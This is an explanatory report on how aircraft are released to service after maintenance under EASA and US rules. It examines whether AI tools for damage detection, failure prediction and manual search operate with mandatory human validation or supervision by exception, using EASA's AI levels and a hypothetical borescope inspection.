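# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop AI in aircraft maintenance release decisions

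## How an aircraft is released after maintenance, and where AI enters

After maintenance, an aircraft may not fly until an authorised person has certified the work in writing, which is known as release to service. The document is called a certificate of release to service in European law, while American rules use the terms approval for "return to service" and, for airlines, "airworthiness release". The person who signs has seldom done all the work and relies on colleagues, instruments and records. AI now supplies some of this information. Software marks damage in photographs of the aircraft, models predict which component will fail, and search tools answer questions from the maintenance manual. An airline can require an engineer to validate each output before it takes effect (human-in-the-loop), or let outputs take effect by default while an engineer supervises and can intervene (human-on-the-loop).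 Choosing between them requires knowing what the engineer has to establish before signing.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014) sets out the European rules. Its annex Part-145 governs the organisations that maintain airliners, and its annex Part-66 governs the licences of maintenance engineers, whom Americans call technicians or mechanics. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance on how to comply. The Commission amends the regulation often, but the latest substantial amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/100* (2026), deals with periodic airworthiness reviews and does not change Part-145.

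### One night's work

Suppose an airliner lands at 11 p.m. and has to leave at 6 a.m. The organisation that manages its continuing airworthiness, usually part of the airline, has sent the maintenance organisation a work order with three items: inspect the outside of the fuselage, replace an actuator that moves the rudder, and repair a reading light.

Before work starts, the maintenance organisation must have the people, parts, tools and instructions ready. Part-145 also requires it to allow for fatigue when planning tasks and shifts. The organisation turns the order into work cards, each of which must either copy the manufacturer's instructions accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual. For a long or complex job, the card divides the work into stages so that the record shows what has been done at a shift handover.

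Each task then goes to an "authorised person", whom the organisation has formally permitted to do or supervise it. That person signs off the task only after it is complete. A trainee can do the work under direct supervision, but the supervisor signs. To prevent repeated mistakes, EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2022/011/R* (2022), the current guidance on Part-145, advises that one person should not fit the same type of component to several systems during one check if the components' failure could affect safety. Otherwise, an engineer who misunderstands the instructions for one engine would misassemble both engines.

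During the fuselage inspection, an engineer notices a dent near the cargo door. The dent is now a finding, a possible defect awaiting a decision. The engineer measures it and compares it with the approved damage data. If the dent is within limits, the engineer records it and the aircraft can fly with it. If it exceeds them, the maintenance organisation must report it to the organisation that manages the aircraft's airworthiness and seek its agreement to a repair, because nobody has ordered that work.

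A third outcome is deferral, either because the maintenance organisation lacks the time or because the managing organisation declines the repair for now. The maintenance organisation can still release the aircraft if the aircraft stays within its approved limitations and the certificate records the incomplete work. Whether the airline may postpone a given job is a matter between the airline and its regulator. Under EASA's guidance, a maintenance organisation that doubts the airline's authority to do so should tell its own regulator before it issues the release.

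Towards morning, someone checks that no tools or loose parts are left in the aircraft and that every removed panel is back in place. The certifying engineer verifies the work and signs the release. EASA's model statement certifies that the specified work "was carried out in accordance with Part-145" and that, in respect of that work, the aircraft is considered ready for release. The maintenance organisation gives the operator a copy of the signed release and keeps the detailed records for three years.

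### Who may sign

Certifying staff are the maintenance engineers authorised to sign the release. They need a Part-66 licence, and their employer must also assess them and issue an authorisation that states which aircraft and work it covers. A policy paper by EASA (2023) sets out what each licence category may release. Category A engineers may release minor scheduled line maintenance and simple repairs that they did themselves. Category B engineers may also release line maintenance that others performed, which is the usual case on a night like the one above. Category C engineers release base maintenance, the heavier work that keeps an airliner in the hangar for longer.

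In base maintenance, support staff with a category B or comparable licence verify the work as it proceeds, and a category C engineer issues the aircraft's release. The category C engineer relies on support staff for much of the close checking, but still visits the hangar regularly and follows the check's progress. Part-145 organisations must use support staff for base maintenance of complex aircraft, including airliners. In an overnight line check, one category B engineer normally both verifies the work and issues the release.

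| Person | Part in the check | What the person signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised person | Does or supervises a task | The sign-off for that task |
| Support staff | Verify tasks during base maintenance | A summary or tally sheet of the work they verified |
| Independent qualified person | Inspects a critical task that someone else did | A record that the task is complete and free of deficiencies |
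| Certifying staff | Verify the work, the process and the aircraft's general condition | The release to service |

According to EASA, verification means monitoring the progress of the work, assisting the people who do it, and checking both the records and the aircraft. It does not mean repeating every task. The certifying engineer may check a familiar job by an experienced colleague less closely, but should check more closely when the job is complex or critical, or when the person doing it is visibly tired. EASA states that the level of verification "cannot be zero", that verification may not consist of paperwork alone, and that nobody can perform it remotely. The engineer who signs makes the final decision on whether to check more.

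### What the signature asserts

Under point 145.A.50 of the European Commission's regulation, certifying staff may issue the release once they have verified that the organisation has properly carried out all the ordered maintenance and "that there are no known non-compliances which endanger flight safety". An engineer can check the first condition by going through the job list card by card. The second condition also covers non-compliances outside the list, but only those that are known.

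The word "known" used to appear elsewhere in the sentence. The older wording was "no non-compliances which are known to endanger flight safety", and EASA still refers readers to a 2015 policy paper for its meaning. Read strictly, the two versions differ. Under the older one, an engineer who knew about a deviation but did not realise it was dangerous might have signed in good conscience. Under the present one, knowing about the deviation is enough, and whether it endangers the flight is a separate question. EASA probably intends no such change, since it still treats the 2015 explanation as valid and used the old phrase again in its 2023 paper.

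EASA's 2022 guidance is fairly concrete about what endangers flight safety. It lists significant cracking, deformation, corrosion or failure of primary structure, any evidence of burning or electrical arcing, significant fuel or hydraulic fluid leaks, and the total failure of a system. It also lists overdue airworthiness directives, which are mandatory safety instructions that regulators issue for an aircraft type. The guidance does not require the maintenance organisation to find or answer for hidden non-compliances that the ordered work would not be expected to reveal.

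The corresponding guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance*, lists the same dangers but lacks the sentence on hidden defects. The older wording in the CAA's *AMC 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* also has the list without that sentence, which suggests that EASA added it in 2022.

A dent that the engineer has measured and found well beyond limits is a known defect. Corrosion under a floor that nobody had orders to lift is hidden, and the release does not cover it. A crack is harder to classify if the work card told the engineer to inspect that skin panel and the engineer overlooked it. Nobody knows about the crack when the certificate is signed, but the exclusion for hidden defects hardly fits, since the purpose of the inspection was to find such cracks. It is also doubtful whether the organisation "properly carried out"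 the ordered work. A missed defect, meaning real damage that a person or a tool fails to report, raises this difficulty whenever the inspection was on the order.

EASA notes that a maintenance release does not necessarily mean that the aircraft is airworthy. The organisation that manages the aircraft's continuing airworthiness remains responsible for ensuring that it is airworthy before each flight.

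American rules divide responsibility in a similar way, with the mechanic responsible for the repair and the owner for the airworthiness of the whole aircraft. The National Business Aviation Association's guide *Aircraft Return to Service Statements* explains that section 43.9 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a logbook entry with a description of the work, the completion date, the name of the person who did the work, and the signature and certificate number of the person who approves it.

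Section 121.709 also requires airlines to prepare an airworthiness release or log entry, signed by an authorised mechanic or repairman. It must certify that the work followed the airline's manual, that an authorised person inspected every item for which the airline requires inspection, that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy, and that the aircraft is safe to operate so far as the work is concerned. The statement about airworthiness again covers only known conditions, but "unairworthy" is broader than "endangers flight safety" because, in American usage, an aircraft that differs from its approved design is unairworthy even if the difference is harmless.

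### The second pair of eyes

Work on the rudder actuator needs more than a sign-off because it is a critical maintenance task. European law defines such a task as one that involves assembling or disturbing a system or part of the aircraft, engine or propeller, where an error "could directly endanger the flight safety". After every critical maintenance task, the organisation must apply an error-capturing method. This is often an independent inspection, but it can also be a functional test or a check of the rigging.

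EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Annex II* (2016) describes that inspection. A qualified person who did not do the work checks it. For a control system, the inspector examines every part that the first engineer disconnected or disturbed, confirms that the system is correctly assembled and locked, moves it through its full range, and checks that the controls act in the right direction. If the task involves software, the inspector checks its version and whether it suits the aircraft's configuration. The work card records both people, and the first engineer signs off after the inspection.

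The inspector needs training and experience in that particular inspection but does not need authority to release aircraft, because an independent inspection covers one task and the release covers the whole order. If only one engineer is present, that engineer may reinspect the work only in unforeseen circumstances. An organisation's failure to assign a second person to the shift does not count as unforeseen.

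The American counterpart is the required inspection item, a task the airline designates because faulty work on it could endanger the aircraft. Section 121.371 bars anyone who did the work from inspecting it, and places inspectors under the control of a separate inspection unit. Commenters asked EASA to make the European rule match this system exactly, but EASA declined, saying that the two regulatory frameworks differ.

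### Where AI output reaches the chain

At the inspection stage, AI can mark damage in images of the aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes operators that photograph an aircraft's exterior with a drone. Software compares the pictures with earlier inspections or with known patterns of damage, such as dents, cracks, corrosion and lightning strikes, and flags areas for closer inspection.

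The inspector therefore receives a set of marked places, each a finding in the same sense as the dent by the cargo door. Somebody still has to decide whether each mark is damage or a false alert (a mark where nothing is wrong), measure any damage and compare it with the limits. According to the article, experienced inspectors still determine whether the aircraft is airworthy. The article is a general account in the trade press and gives no error rates.

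Failure prediction enters the process much earlier, often before a work order exists. Aircraft health monitoring uses data from sensors on engines, hydraulics and other systems to detect or predict faults. A slight rise in engine vibration may not justify action by itself, but a model that compares it with the history of similar aircraft may identify it as an early sign of failure and recommend inspecting or replacing the part.

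The recommendation goes to the airline's maintenance team, which can schedule the work for planned downtime. If the team accepts it, the task goes on the work order, and the engineer in the hangar may see no sign that it came from a prediction. If the model fails to detect a deteriorating pump, no task is added, and the certifying engineer has no work on the pump to verify.

Answers retrieved from manuals reach the engineer during the job. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which aircraft technicians spent 20 to 40 per cent of their time looking for information. One task involving a connector in the anti-skid system of an Airbus A320 required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Keyword search is of limited help because manufacturers use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer". Some technicians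 therefore start work without reading the instructions in full.

Ha and colleagues built a research prototype that answers technicians' questions from the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. Earlier tools searched only the text of manuals, which limited them because technicians work from diagrams and tables. The prototype treats each page as an image. A model converts small patches of the page, and the words of the technician's question, into lists of numbers that represent their content. It scores each page by how well its patches match those words and returns the five best pages. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads these pages and writes an answer. The technician gets both the pages and the answer after about 17 seconds, at a cost of less than one cent.

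To test the tool, the researchers had another language model write 400 questions and reference answers from the manual, divided evenly among procedures, diagrams, safety warnings and specifications. Two specialists in maintenance research and two certified mechanics reviewed them and corrected unrealistic questions. Retrieval scored 93.37 per cent on a measure of how often the right page was among the five retrieved, so the tool missed it about once in fifteen questions. The written answers scored 87.20 per cent for similarity in meaning to the reference answers.

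That second figure measures similarity in meaning, not the share of correct answers, and a sentence with the wrong torque value can score as very similar to the right one. The questions may also have been easier than those asked in a working hangar, because a model wrote them from the manual, probably in similar vocabulary. No technician used the tool on a job in this test, and an airliner's documentation is far larger and more scattered than one Cessna manual. The study supports the claim that such a tool can find pages quickly, but it did not measure whether maintenance improves.

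The page the tool retrieves and the answer it generates also differ in legal standing. Part-145 requires the organisation to use current, applicable maintenance data. A retrieved page meets this requirement as long as the tool holds the latest revision. The generated answer is a paraphrase, so an engineer who tightens a bolt to the torque value it gives has followed the approved data only if the page gives the same value.

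## What the two arrangements mean in practice

An airline that gives its engineers such tools has to decide whether an output takes effect when nobody responds to it. That choice determines whether the arrangement is human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. For example, software might mark a dent near the cargo door in an image that the engineer never opens. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the mark enters no record and closes no work card until a person has confirmed or rejected it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the software might record the dent as within limits under the engineer's supervision, and that entry stands unless the engineer overturns it.

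Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, make the same distinction for systems that control aircraft and spacecraft. They consider approval suitable for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person has time to evaluate each recommendation. They consider supervision suitable where a person may be too slow, or where nobody needs to approve every decision. They also describe human-out-of-the-loop systems, which act on their own, perhaps after some initial guidance, for instance where regular communication is impossible.

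Speed matters less in a hangar than in flight, because a dent will not change while an engineer comes to inspect it. If an airline prefers supervision, the reason is therefore usually the number of AI outputs to review.

However, whether inaction is safe depends on what the output recommends. An unconfirmed damage mark that keeps a work card open also keeps the aircraft on the ground until somebody deals with it. A predicted pump failure has the opposite effect if the maintenance team has to approve each prediction and overlooks this one, because no task goes on the work order and the aircraft flies with the failing pump. If the software added tasks by default, the same oversight would lead to an inspection. Human-in-the-loop guarantees only that the output has no effect without a person, which is not always the cautious result.

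### Older names for the same choice

Cockpit researchers named both arrangements long before AI was used in aircraft maintenance. Charles Billings, who studied flight-deck automation at NASA, distinguished management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter later studied how airline pilots work under each. The older names make the default clearer, since silence counts as agreement under management by exception.

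*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. The two arrangements can therefore be adjacent levels on the scale, and the same screen showing the same image could serve both.

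In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension. A machine can take over different kinds of work, and the degree of automation can vary from one kind to the next. They named four functions, which map onto the drone inspection of a fuselage as follows:

- **Information acquisition** is sensing and recording data. The drone photographs the fuselage.
- **Information analysis** is drawing inferences from the data. Software compares the photographs with earlier ones and marks a possible dent.
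- **Decision-making** is choosing between alternatives. Someone, or some program, chooses between recording the dent, ordering a repair and deferring it.
- **Action implementation** is carrying out the choice, for example by writing the entry in the aircraft's records.

An airline could fully automate acquisition and analysis and leave the decision and the record to an engineer. Most people would call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, which is accurate for the decision. But if the software failed to mark a dent, the engineer would not know there was a decision to make about it. The terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" are therefore incomplete unless they specify which function the human performs or supervises.

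### One term with two meanings

Researchers disagree on what the terms mean. In *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025) use "human-in-the-loop" for a system that works alone and hands over to a person only when its confidence is low, which they present as the common definition. Their example is a virtual support agent from the software company ServiceNow, which typically escalates when its confidence that it has understood the request falls below about 60 per cent. A technician who types in an error code may get an automatic answer, while one who describes a loud grinding noise will probably reach a human expert.

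The test of inaction gives a different result for each half of that system. The system sends out high-confidence answers whether or not anyone is watching, but holds low-confidence cases until a person reviews them. Hobbs and Li would not call the high-confidence half human-in-the-loop, because nobody approves those answers.

Wulf and colleagues call mandatory approval "human-in-command". They also describe a "human-in-the-process" mode, in which an automated workflow stops at a fixed point for a task that only a person may do, such as approving the dispatch of a technician. Their "human-on-the-loop" is close to the usual meaning, in which a supervisor watches and intervenes at will, but it excludes automatic escalation, so the supervisor has to notice problems unaided. They built the scheme from business-software vendors' public documents, and it describes what those vendors sell for customer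 and field service. Wulf and colleagues did not test how well people work in each mode.

One example from Wulf and colleagues is close to aircraft health monitoring. In a Microsoft product for field service, sensors detect increased vibration in a machine, a model predicts a failure, and the software creates a work order, schedules a technician and orders the parts. The researchers class this as human-out-of-the-loop, although a technician still does the work.

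The word "approver" can also mislead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts a scale of autonomy in which the user is an "approver" when the AI stops for permission only in specified risky situations and otherwise proceeds without it. An airline that buys a tool with "human approval" therefore needs to find out which outputs the software holds for approval.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act, calling a system "human-in-the-loop" does not automatically exempt it from the strictest duties, according to a law firm's summary, *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook* (Popescu, 2026). The Commission also looks at how people make the decisions in practice. The draft concerns sensitive uses such as recruitment, but an engineer who accepts sixty marks with one click would raise the same question about how the decision is made.

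### EASA's levels of AI

EASA avoids the two popular terms and classifies AI by level. The scheme appears in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the second issue of a concept paper that prepares the ground for formal rules and covers maintenance organisations among others. It builds on the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and adds the idea of authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The parties are the AI system and the end user, the person who works with it. For automatic functions, EASA distinguishes four degrees of human control:

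- **Directed:** the end user can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised:** the end user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and actions in relative independence.
- **Safeguarded:** the end user oversees the operation and can override selected decisions when safety or security requires it, after an alert.
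- **Non-supervised:** no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

The table gives EASA's levels. Its last column applies the test of inaction, which is not part of EASA's scheme.

| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority | If the end user does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the acquisition or analysis of information | Full | No decision follows |
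| 1B, human assistance | Supports a decision | Full | No decision follows |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decision, automatic action | Full | The action goes ahead, unless the decision was the user's to make |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | The action goes ahead |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | The action goes ahead |
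| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | None, as there is no end user | The action goes ahead |

Under these definitions, software that marks possible damage in an image is Level 1A. So is a model that predicts a pump failure, because EASA counts prediction as information. A tool that suggests what to do, such as replacing the pump, is Level 1B because it supports a decision. The engineer's choice can be limited to accepting or amending the suggestion.

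EASA's examples for the higher levels come mostly from flying. An automatic landing is 2A, because the pilot can break it off at any moment. A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human pilot and renegotiates the division of tasks in flight is 2B. An operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert works with a 3A system.

### Why the terms and the levels do not match

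The software vendor iFactory's *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation* pairs human-in-the-loop with Level 1 and human-on-the-loop with Level 2. This pairing is partly right. A tool belongs at Level 1 if it makes no decisions and a person reviews every output before it is used. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents one such tool, which proposes possible hazards to safety analysts, and places it at Level 1A. An expert reviews every proposal before it enters any document that matters for certification.

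The problem starts at Level 2A, which covers both defaults. In an automatic landing, the aircraft lands if the pilot does nothing, which is management by exception. But EASA also puts at 2A an assistant that does nothing until the pilot chooses an approach, then configures the aircraft for it. EASA describes the pilot's authority as full in both cases, meaning that the pilot can cross-check and override everything, not that the pilot approves everything beforehand.

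Level 1 does not guarantee that the engineer sees every alternative either, since a tool that presents only some of them still counts as 1B. EASA also allows automatic actions at Level 1 and disregards them in the classification, as long as the system cannot make decisions.

Supervision spans several of EASA's levels. The automatic landing at 2A, the virtual co-pilot at 2B and the drone fleet at 3A all continue by default while a person watches or waits for an alert. The system that Wulf and colleagues call human-in-the-loop is probably closest to 3A, since the person gets involved only when the software escalates an uncertain case. "Human-in-the-loop" could therefore describe a tool near the bottom of EASA's scale or one near the top, depending on whose definition an airline uses.

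An arrangement is a way of using a tool, which an airline can change with a setting or a procedure, whereas an EASA level belongs to the AI system itself and is static. The level reflects the highest the system reaches at full capability, and an applicant unsure between two levels must assume the higher. For example, if an airline stops a tool from making record entries automatically and has engineers confirm each entry, it has moved from supervision to validation, but the tool's level stays the same.

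### What the 2026 draft changes

The levels are still under revision. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds guidance for Level 3, where the end user is "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". The 2024 issue listed Level 3 in its table but gave no guidance for it.

The bottom of the scale has also changed. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a Level 0 that was absent from the 2024 table. Level 0 AI acquires and analyses information but does not interact directly with an end user and has no link to decision-making. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft's opening chapters, the sub-levels from 1A to 3B remain, and Level 0 differs from Level 1 only in whether an end user interacts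 directly with the AI.

The blogger also describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors it, emulating a human supervisor. If the final text keeps delegated oversight, a system could count as overseen even though no person is watching it, which would make the ordinary meaning of human-on-the-loop too broad to be useful.

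None of this binds a maintenance organisation yet. AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first formal rule proposal on AI, published in November 2025. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposed rules also classify systems by their level of authority and their safety impact.

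### One borescope inspection, two arrangements

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a work card calls for a check of a turbine stage with 80 blades by borescope, a thin camera that an inspector passes inside the engine. A colleague turns the rotor so that each blade passes the lens, and the camera records 8,000 frames. Software then discards blurred frames and near-duplicates, leaving 2,000. The inspector has watched the live picture, mainly to steer the camera, but nobody reviews the 6,000 discarded frames. A damage detector scores the remaining frames and marks those above a set threshold. It marks 30 frames, which show 12 different blades, and marks no frames of the other 68.

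The steps up to this point are the same under both arrangements. Under human-in-the-loop, the inspector now opens all 30 marked frames, decides whether each mark shows damage or is a false alert, and compares any damage with the limits in the engine manual. The software may suggest "within limits", but this enters the record only when the inspector accepts it. If the inspector is called away halfway through, the inspection remains incomplete and the card stays open.

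Whether the inspector reviews the 68 unmarked blades depends on what the airline counts as a recommendation. If only a mark counts, the inspector never reviews those blades, and the software's implicit classification of them as sound takes effect without validation. A crack that the detector missed would be on one of them. If the absence of a mark also counts as a recommendation to accept the blade, the inspector has to review all 80 blades, and the software may save little time. Only this broader reading fully satisfies the definition of human-in-the-loop. A buyer could easily overlook the difference, because in both versions the inspector validates everything on the screen.

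With human-on-the-loop, the software also measures the damage. If it finds that ten of the 12 marked blades are within limits and two are beyond them, it records the ten as acceptable and alerts the inspector to the two. The inspector sees a summary of the whole stage and can open any stored frame, but does not have to. If the inspector does nothing, the results for the other 78 blades stand, but the two alerts keep the card open. This arrangement therefore still requires the inspector's consent for the worst damage, provided that the software has recognised it as such.

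In either arrangement, the inspector can reverse a result before signing off the task. The certifying engineer can also question it, ask for another look or refuse to sign the release. But they can only review frames that still exist. If the software deletes the frames it discards, and a crack appeared only in a discarded, blurred frame, someone would have to film the blade again to find it, but nobody would have a reason to. After the release, the aircraft would fly with the cracked blade until another inspection or a fault revealed the crack.

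In both cases, the certifying engineer may receive the same card, which lists the damage and carries an authorised person's signature for the inspection. The card doesn't have to show whether that person reviewed 80 blades, 12 or two. To show the difference, the airline would have to record which blades a person reviewed, along with the software's version and threshold.

### A human signature with unsupervised steps behind it

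The release is human-in-the-loop whichever arrangement the airline chooses for its tools, because the aircraft stays on the ground until the certifying engineer signs. An airline can therefore truthfully say that a human approves every release, even when the inspector supervises the earlier steps by exception. Each of those steps can have a different default. Under supervision by exception, the frame filter runs with nobody watching, the software accepts ten damaged blades unless someone objects, and two more wait for a decision.

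EASA requires verification to include the aircraft as well as the records, but this gives limited protection here. The certifying engineer can look at the engine but cannot see a turbine blade from outside. Checking the blade means repeating part of the borescope inspection, which EASA does not require for every task.

The AI levels would not necessarily expose the frame filter either. EASA advises applicants not to split a system into small functions when they classify it, because functions that the end user was never meant to oversee could push the level too high. That is reasonable for classifying whole systems, but it means that a borescope tool could be classified as Level 1, with full authority for the end user, even though part of it discards three quarters of the images unsupervised. The new Level 0 fits the filter only in part. The filter has no direct contact with the inspector,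 but its output is linked to decision-making, since a discarded frame can determine whether anyone learns of a crack.

In its conference paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks for a workable role with training, clear responsibility and the means to override. More usefully, it says that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification, the formal evidence that its output is reliable, if someone fully and independently verifies that output. If the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. An inspector who checks only the 12 blades marked by the borescope tool relies on the software for the other 68, so the tool would need qualification for what it leaves unmarked.

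## The case for validating every recommendation

An inspector who opens the pictures of all 80 blades in the borescope example does much of the work that the airline bought the software to save. The case for doing this work anyway has three parts. Somebody must be able to answer for the result, engineers have knowledge of the aircraft that the tool lacks, and an airline needs less proof that a tool is reliable if a person fully checks its output.

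### Grounds for a signature

EASA's 2024 concept paper defines accountability as responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, together with the ability to explain one's aims, motivations and reasons. An inspector who measures a dent before signing for it can give its depth, the limit and the manual page where the limit appears. If the inspector instead signs after accepting the software's entry without measuring the dent, they can report only that the software classed it as within limits, and cannot explain why the aircraft is safe to fly with it.

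Engineers already rely on tools and work that they have not checked themselves, but they have reasons to. They do not re-measure every bolt after tightening it with a torque wrench, because the wrench is regularly calibrated against a known standard. The certifying engineer does not repeat every task a colleague has done, because the colleague holds an authorisation, signs for the task and can answer questions about it. Image-recognition software holds no authorisation, cannot sign, and usually gives no reason for leaving a blade unmarked. If it accepts a damaged blade by default, the inspector's sign-off covers a decision that no person made.

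This argument applies to the person who signs off the task and does not require the certifying engineer to open the same images again. It is also limited because, as with the torque wrench, good evidence about an instrument can replace a check of each reading. Accountability therefore requires the engineer to have either checked the output or seen sound evidence that the tool is reliable. Without such evidence, validating each output is the natural choice.

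### EASA's example of damage detection

EASA applies much the same reasoning in a worked example in the concept paper on thermographic inspection of composite structures. The inspector warms a part and photographs it with an infrared camera in a colder room. Damage changes how the material stores and conducts heat, so water inside a honeycomb panel or a separation between layers appears as a patch of different temperature.

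In the example, software on portable test equipment highlights suspicious areas and classifies any damage by type and severity. It could also recognise which part of the aircraft the picture shows and display earlier repairs, modifications and the allowable damage size at that spot, which inspectors now look up in handbooks. According to EASA, the same approach would suit ordinary photographs, X-rays and ultrasonic scans, with a separately trained model for each type of image.

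EASA places this system at Level 1B because it helps the inspector decide whether the structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a deeper inspection or a repair before the aircraft returns to service. The inspector makes the final decision and signs off the inspection. EASA considers higher levels technically possible later, but they would require changes to the regulations and to the "current philosophy about how maintenance is performed".

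EASA expects software to help mainly by making inspections more consistent. Much maintenance takes place at night, when people's attention varies, and software would reduce the effect of that variation. But EASA also names complacency and over-reliance as risks. If the software classifies a detail as harmless, an inspector who trusts it may look less thoroughly than inspectors do today. Many inspections exist to find damage before it grows to a critical size, so missing it can affect safety.

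EASA's brief answer is that, as long as a person makes the final decision, this risk arises in combination with human factors, which maintenance organisations' safety management systems already cover. This is only partly reassuring, because those systems depend heavily on people reporting errors, and nobody reports a crack that both the software and the inspector have missed. The example is also a design exercise about an imagined product. It shows what EASA would consider a sensible first step, but includes no trial of how inspectors behave with such a tool.

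### What the engineer knows and the tool does not

The thermographic software would work only on the structures, materials and kinds of damage in its training data. EASA compares this restriction to the qualifications of human inspectors, which also cover only particular methods and structures. But inspectors usually know when they are outside that range, whereas the software may classify an unfamiliar panel without any warning, so someone has to notice that the panel is of the wrong kind.

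Other knowledge never reaches the software. Suppose a driver tells the inspector that a catering truck hit a composite fuselage an hour ago. The photograph shows a shallow mark, which the software compares with the limits and classes as acceptable. An impact can separate the layers inside a composite while leaving little trace on the surface, so the inspector orders an ultrasonic scan. The software may have measured the mark correctly and still given the wrong advice, because it did not have the driver's report. If its classification had taken effect by default, the report would not have helped unless the inspector had chosen to open that entry.

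In EASA's other maintenance example, a model would estimate when a certain area of an individual aircraft needs inspection for corrosion. A planning engineer would then weigh that estimate against factors it does not cover: hangar space, the aircraft's schedule, access to the area and the chance of combining several tasks. Because the decision is so complex, EASA expects the first version only to advise. It says the system could advance as far as Level 3A, scheduling inspections by itself, if these factors could be ignored.

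Most of what the planning engineer knows in that example is logistical, and an airline could feed much of it into the software. The argument based on the engineer's knowledge therefore weakens as airlines connect their records. It remains strong for facts nobody has written down, such as the driver's remark, a smell of fuel or a colleague's doubt about a reading.

Personal knowledge can also mislead. An inspector who remembers harmless scratches at the same place on ten other aircraft may mistake a crack the AI correctly marked for another scratch. Validation lets the inspector discard that finding, so it improves the result only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

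### Why a checked tool needs less proof

An airline has to know how often a tool fails before relying on it without checking. EASA applies the same principle in its September 2026 conference paper, where a tool can be exempt from qualification if its output is fully and independently verified.

The idea is familiar from aircraft software. Under DO-178C, the standard for software on board airliners, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. If a program suggests tests and an engineer reviews all of them, the program does not need qualification.

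Having a person validate every recommendation can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed to justify using a detector. Suppose a detector finds the crack in all 29 cracked blades in a test. A detector that missed one crack in ten would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The result therefore supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the detector misses fewer than one crack in ten. To support a claim of fewer than one in a thousand, the detector would have to find every crack in about 3,000 cracked blades. Few airlines could collect that many of a single type, and a change to the camera or the model might mean repeating the test.

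In its thermographic example, EASA proposes a simpler test, based on how inspectors already adjust their equipment using test pieces with artificial defects that the aircraft manufacturer defines. The maintenance organisation would train the model on a data set that the manufacturer defines, then demonstrate that the model classifies all the standard samples correctly. EASA points out that maintenance organisations may already use alternative equipment if they verify that it is equivalent to what the manufacturer specifies. AI would qualify on the same terms if the organisation showed its regulator that the tool detects damage equally well.

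The comparison with calibration holds only partly. An ultrasonic probe responds to physical properties that a test piece reproduces. A trained model might learn to recognise the samples, and if the same samples are used for training and testing, a perfect score is little evidence of how well it detects real damage. In its 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a model generalises, meaning it also works on cases outside its training data. Until a manufacturer has that evidence, it is safer to use the tool with a full check by an inspector.

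The principle requires verification to be both full and independent, and an airline could easily meet one condition without the other. In the borescope example, full verification has to include the unmarked blades. Independent verification presumably means that the software's result does not determine the inspector's, although EASA does not define "independent" in the paper.

A hypothetical example shows why the inspector's judgment should be independent of the software's. Suppose that, among 1,000 cracked blades, the software and an inspector would each miss 100 if working alone, and that the inspector confirms every correct mark the software makes. If the inspector examines the unmarked blades as carefully as before, and the cracks that are hard for the software are no harder than average for a person, about 10 cracks escape both. But suppose the lack of a mark makes the inspector less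 careful, as experiments on automation bias have often found, and the inspector misses 60 of the 100 cracks that the software missed. The inspector has still looked at every blade, but 60 cracks get through instead of about 10. That is fewer than either would miss alone, but the airline is relying on the software more than its procedures suggest.

One way to keep the inspector's judgement independent is to have them record it before the software shows its marks. This takes at least as long as an inspection without AI, so the airline gains a second opinion but saves no labour.

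Validation also gives the airline a record of the tool's errors, since it learns something about them each time an inspector rejects a mark or finds an unmarked crack. After some years, that record might support the tool's qualification. But when the tool and the inspector both miss a crack, the record shows a sound blade that the tool correctly left unmarked. The record will therefore make the tool look better than it is unless the airline compares it with a more sensitive inspection or with later discoveries of damage.

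### What the law requires so far

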